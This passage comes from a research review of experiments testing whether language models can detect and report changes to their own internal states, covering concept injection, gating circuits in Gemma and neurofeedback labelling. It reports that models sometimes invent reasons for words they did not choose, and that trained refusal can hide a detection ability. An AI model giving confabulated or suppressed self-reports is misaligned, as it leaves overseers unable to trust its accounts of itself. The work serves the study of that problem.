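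Rousse could reply that this is only causal updating, in which an input leads to a new output, and not revision for a reason. But people's revisions have causes too, so the difference has to be in what those causes are sensitive to. Researchers could test this by giving a model strong and weak objections to both right and wrong answers, all in the same confident tone. A model that merely defers to users would change its answers equally often in every case, while one that responds to reasons would change them mainly after strong objections.

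Success on such a test would meet part of Rousse's requirement for revision, but not the other requirements. Developers could add persistence by storing a model's claims and giving it the record in later conversations. Zakharova's objection would then apply again, because the model would treat a false record the same way as a true one. It is harder to say what would show that a model has its own motivation towards truth when developers have trained it by rewarding correct answers.

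## Whether models can report changes in their internal states

When a model describes its own internal state, researchers usually have no record of that state to compare with the description. If they change the state themselves, they know what the model should report and can score its report as right or wrong.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models with this method, which he calls concept injection. For a concept such as bread, it works as follows:

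1. He gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the hidden state just before the reply. He subtracts the average state for many other words, which leaves a vector for bread.
2. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
3. On an injection trial, he adds the vector to the hidden states at one layer, from just before the words "Trial 1" until the end of the reply.
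4. He asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

A second model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent and the model said yes, claimed to notice a thought, and only then named the concept. The order matters because the vector also makes the model likely to talk about bread. A model that has just written "bread" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong, as any reader could, without detecting a change in its internal states.

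The yes-or-no question also guards against the model answering correctly without noticing its internal state. If Lindsey had asked only what the model was thinking about, it might have said "bread" because the vector made that word more likely. That report would be accurate and caused by the state, even if the model had noticed nothing. But a vector for bread has no obvious tendency to make the model answer "yes".

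Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of injection trials at the most effective strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, far below the success rate.

Opus 4.1 missed the injection on most trials. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the vector was influencing its words even though it didn't report it. Strong injections could make the model incoherent, or lead it to describe specks of dust as if it could see them.

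The injection might have made the model more inclined to say yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also have said yes so that it could talk about the concept. When he let it discuss any concept after saying no, it still detected 18% of injections.

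The ability depended heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

### Whether the model meant to say it

In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. All the models did better than chance at both naming the concept and copying the sentence, so the injection did not simply make them misread the text. In a third, he told models to think about aquariums while they copied a sentence. Their hidden states represented aquariums more strongly than when he told them not to think about aquariums, but the concept was often above its usual level in that case too.

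A further experiment tested how a model decides whether an answer was its own. Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind after reading a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, for example "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally said it was an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, it more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason.

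Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to have relied at least partly on comparing the reply with its earlier states, not only on working out from the text what it would have said. The effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through the network. Detecting injections worked best at a different layer, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

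This goes further than the evidence that models treat text as their own because of where it appears in a conversation. But the experiment also shows that injecting a state can mislead the model, which treated the state Lindsey injected as its own intention. In this respect, the state resembles one of Evans's quasi-memories.

### A signal that does not reach the answer

Lindsey's main test continued the injection while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) stopped the injection before asking about it. They wrote both sides of the first exchange in advance and injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, while it processed that exchange. They asked about the injection in the next exchange, so the model could detect it only through what remained in its stored computations on the earlier text.

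The model's answers gave almost no sign that it had detected the injection. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so the answer was still "no". The researchers also applied the model's final step, which turns a hidden state into token probabilities, to the hidden states in earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

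The researchers then added a background text about how a model could access its earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, compared with 0.8% without one. The first set of answers alone would not have revealed this ability.

Other results make it harder to treat a "yes" as a report about the injection. The model was most accurate, at 84%, when a vague question followed meaningless filler text. It did about as well when told, falsely, that the researchers had retrained its weights. The background text that had raised Qwen's accuracy lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

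Injection hardly changed the answers to control questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on those that tend to confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With several of the prompts, this change was larger than the change for the question about injection. Part of the effect may therefore come from injection swaying any answer the model is unsure about.

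A general disturbance would not explain how the model could pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, a reading of a late layer identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

### How Gemma arrives at "yes" or "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced part of the computation in Gemma 3 27B, the model from the trivia experiments. Lindsey was one of the researchers. They broke the model's activity down into features, as in the work on familiar names, and found a two-stage process:

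1. When there is no injection, a set of features in later layers pushes the answer towards "no". The researchers call these features gates.
2. An injected concept activates many features in the layers just after the injection. Some relate to the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to more general things, such as interjections.
3. These earlier features suppress the gates.
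4. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "yes".

When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during injection trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from injection trials into trials without an injection made the model claim to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

The gates had much less effect on naming the concept. To measure naming separately, the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model fill in the concept. Returning the gates to normal lowered naming accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting an injection and naming the injected concept therefore depend on largely different parts of the network.

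The process seems to develop after the initial training on text. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Researchers can download a version of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of its training. Training on example answers was not enough for it to tell trials with a thought from trials without one, and it first did so after training on preferences between pairs of answers. Macar and colleagues do not know why preference training helps here, whereas in the work by Xie and colleagues it made models overconfident about their answers.

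Later training also makes models less likely to report changes in their internal states. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers weakened Gemma's learned tendency to refuse, its detection rate for fairly weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers conclude that the model had an ability it was not showing.

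Signal detection theory gives a way to check this. The later rates imply a sensitivity of

$$d' = z(0.638) - z(0.073) \approx 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.8.$$

Before the change, Gemma detected 10.8% of injections. If its sensitivity was the same then as after the change, its false-alarm rate would have been about 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The change may therefore have made the model more likely to answer yes without making it better at distinguishing trials with an injection from those without one. This supports the researchers' conclusion and means that a low detection rate can reflect a model's reluctance to answer yes more than its lack of access to its own states.

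Training can also improve the ability itself. Macar and colleagues trained a small adjustment to Gemma on 400 concepts. Detection on 100 new concepts rose by 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. If the model had only become more willing to say yes, it should have produced some. But the training supplied the correct answer for each trial, so the result does not show what the model could have learned about its states without that feedback.

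### Noticing a change without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) examined models' answers when they detect an injected concept but name the wrong one. The study injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected an injection in up to 54% of its usable replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%.

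Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three quarters of these guesses were "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words whatever the researchers had injected. They were not often related to the injected concept, as "rain" is to "snow", which would be expected if the model had partial access to it.

Two further experiments distinguished detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When the researchers stopped the injection just before the reply, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but mentioned the injected concept much less often for injections at later layers. In another test, they replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept itself, such as "Bread". This improved Qwen's ability to name the concept more than its ability to detect the injection. Without an injection, the word never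 led either model to report one.

The timing also fits, since wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies and right answers came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, while the continuing injection gradually pushes them to talk about the right concept. This would also explain how Pearson-Vogel's model could choose the right concept from a list, because an earlier injection may leave a concept more probable without the model recognising it as the injected one.

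However, the evidence that models notice injections is weaker than the detection rates suggest. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at layers where this was not the case, Qwen made other false claims. With a strong injection at layer 30, it said 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16% of coherent replies. At the layers the researchers relied on, Qwen claimed injections into itself more often than it made these other claims. The researchers had interpreted the comparison with another model differently in an earlier version of their paper, which suggests that such controls are hard to interpret.

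If they are right, a model that notices an injection, much like the robot when its bumper switch closed, has evidence that something is wrong but not of what is wrong.

### Learning labels for one's own activations

In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues tested self-monitoring without inserting anything. They adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a live reading of their brain activity and learn to control it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe the design:

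1. Collect sentences about people's actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and label each as an ethical violation or not.
2. Record the model's hidden states as it reads the sentences, and choose a direction in them. It can be the direction that best separates the two labels, or one along which the states vary most.
3. Measure how far each sentence's hidden state lies along this direction, and divide the sentences into two groups accordingly. The group is the sentence's new label.
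4. Show the model a series of sentences with their new labels, then ask it to label another sentence.

The new labels come from the model's own activations, so Ji-An and colleagues took above-chance accuracy as evidence that the model could monitor those activations. They also asked models to shift their activations towards a given label, and the models had some success.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel object that a label can be derived from an activation and still be easy to predict from the sentence. If the chosen direction separates ethical violations from other actions, a model can learn from the examples to label the violations without using any information about itself.

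They state the requirement in terms of information. Let $t$ be the sentence, $h(t)$ the hidden state and $y = g(h(t))$ the label. The mutual information $I(t; y)$, which measures how much the sentence reveals about the label, should be low, while $I(h(t); y)$ should be high. No task could meet this requirement if it is taken literally, because with fixed weights the sentence determines the hidden state and therefore the label. The requirement makes sense if it concerns an observer who sees the sentences but not the model's weights.

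To test the objection, the researchers randomly shuffled the ethical labels before using them to find a direction. This still produced a definite direction in the hidden states, but it no longer corresponded to the meaning of the sentences. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B had scored well above chance on the original labels, but on the new labels their accuracy fell close to what they would have achieved by always giving the more common label.

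This undermines the original evidence, but it does not show that the models lack access to their activations. An arbitrary direction in a space with thousands of dimensions may be very hard to find from a few hundred examples, even for a system that can read its own states.

Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the labels for the directions of greatest variation, using only the vectors that the model looks up for each token before any further computation. These classifiers did about as well as the language models, and sometimes better.

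The researchers found the same problem in a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where the labels measured which of two conflicting beliefs was dominant in a model's hidden states. For example, a model might have learned that the capital of France is Paris, while the prompt contained evidence for Rome. Gemma 3 27B predicted the label for the learned belief 48% of the time. A classifier given only the vectors for "France" and "Rome" did so 57% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifier had a training set of 450 examples and Gemma was given only 30.

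### Altered states and altered prompts

Singh and colleagues also added a condition to Lindsey's test. In some trials, they did not edit the hidden states directly but added statements such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi" to the prompt. A model that monitors its internal states should be able to tell these trials from those with an injection.

The researchers first gave models only two options, an injection or nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected some injections with few false alarms, as Claude had. But both models also reported injections when the researchers had only changed the prompt. This is not surprising, since neither option described a changed prompt.

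The researchers then added a third answer option, that the prompt had been manipulated. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. With different wording, Llama mistook injections for prompt manipulation about as often as it identified them correctly. Qwen2.5-72B, which had detected almost nothing with two options, did little better with three. None of the models reliably distinguished an altered internal state from an altered prompt.

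The injections that worked best for these models were at layers 2 to 8, whereas Lindsey's were about two thirds of the way through the network. A vector added so early may affect the model much as a change in wording would, leaving the model little chance of telling the two apart. The researchers also tried later layers, and reported the settings where each model did best. They concede that, for most injections, some prompt would probably produce similar hidden states. If so, even a system with good access to its own states would sometimes fail this test.

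Given these controls, the neurofeedback results are not evidence that a model reads its own activations, because learning about the sentences explains them equally well. In the open models, success in Lindsey's test is also not evidence that a model monitors its internal states in particular, because a general sensitivity to anything irregular would be enough to succeed.

The controls do not overturn the basic finding about injection. When the prompt is identical and only the hidden states differ, any difference in the answers must come from those states. Singh and colleagues accept that this gives the model an advantage over anyone who sees only the text. They did not test Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its hidden states, and they did not repeat Lindsey's forced-reply experiment. They say their results do not rule out introspection.

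They also argue more generally that a model's answers alone can never establish introspection. A model that classifies a film review as positive also computes its answer from hidden states, and nobody considers this introspection. For a strong form of introspection, they require a distinct second-order process. An intervention that damages a model's reports about a computation but leaves the computation intact might provide evidence of such a process. They see the circuit in Gemma as a first step, though it could be just an anomaly detector. The patching experiments on Gemma's stored confidence come closer to this standard, since they damaged Gemma's judgment of an answer it had already given.

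### An inserted concept and a false belief

For finding errors, what triggers the ability matters more than whether it counts as introspection. The injected states were out of place because nothing in the conversation gave the model a reason to represent bread, but they were not false, since the concept of bread is neither true nor false.

A false belief need not produce an unusual internal state. If a model learned a wrong birthday from its training text, then by the two-worlds argument its hidden states would be the same if the date were true, so a detector of unusual states would have nothing to detect. If a researcher then injected a vector for the correct date, the detector might well react to it, even though that date is true.

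Some errors involve a mismatch between the model's output and its earlier states. In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 usually said it had not intended a word that it had shown no sign of being about to say. A similar check might catch an error in which random sampling picks a date that the model had given a probability of 2%, though Lindsey did not test this. It would not catch a wrong date that the model had learned, because that answer would match the states that produced it.
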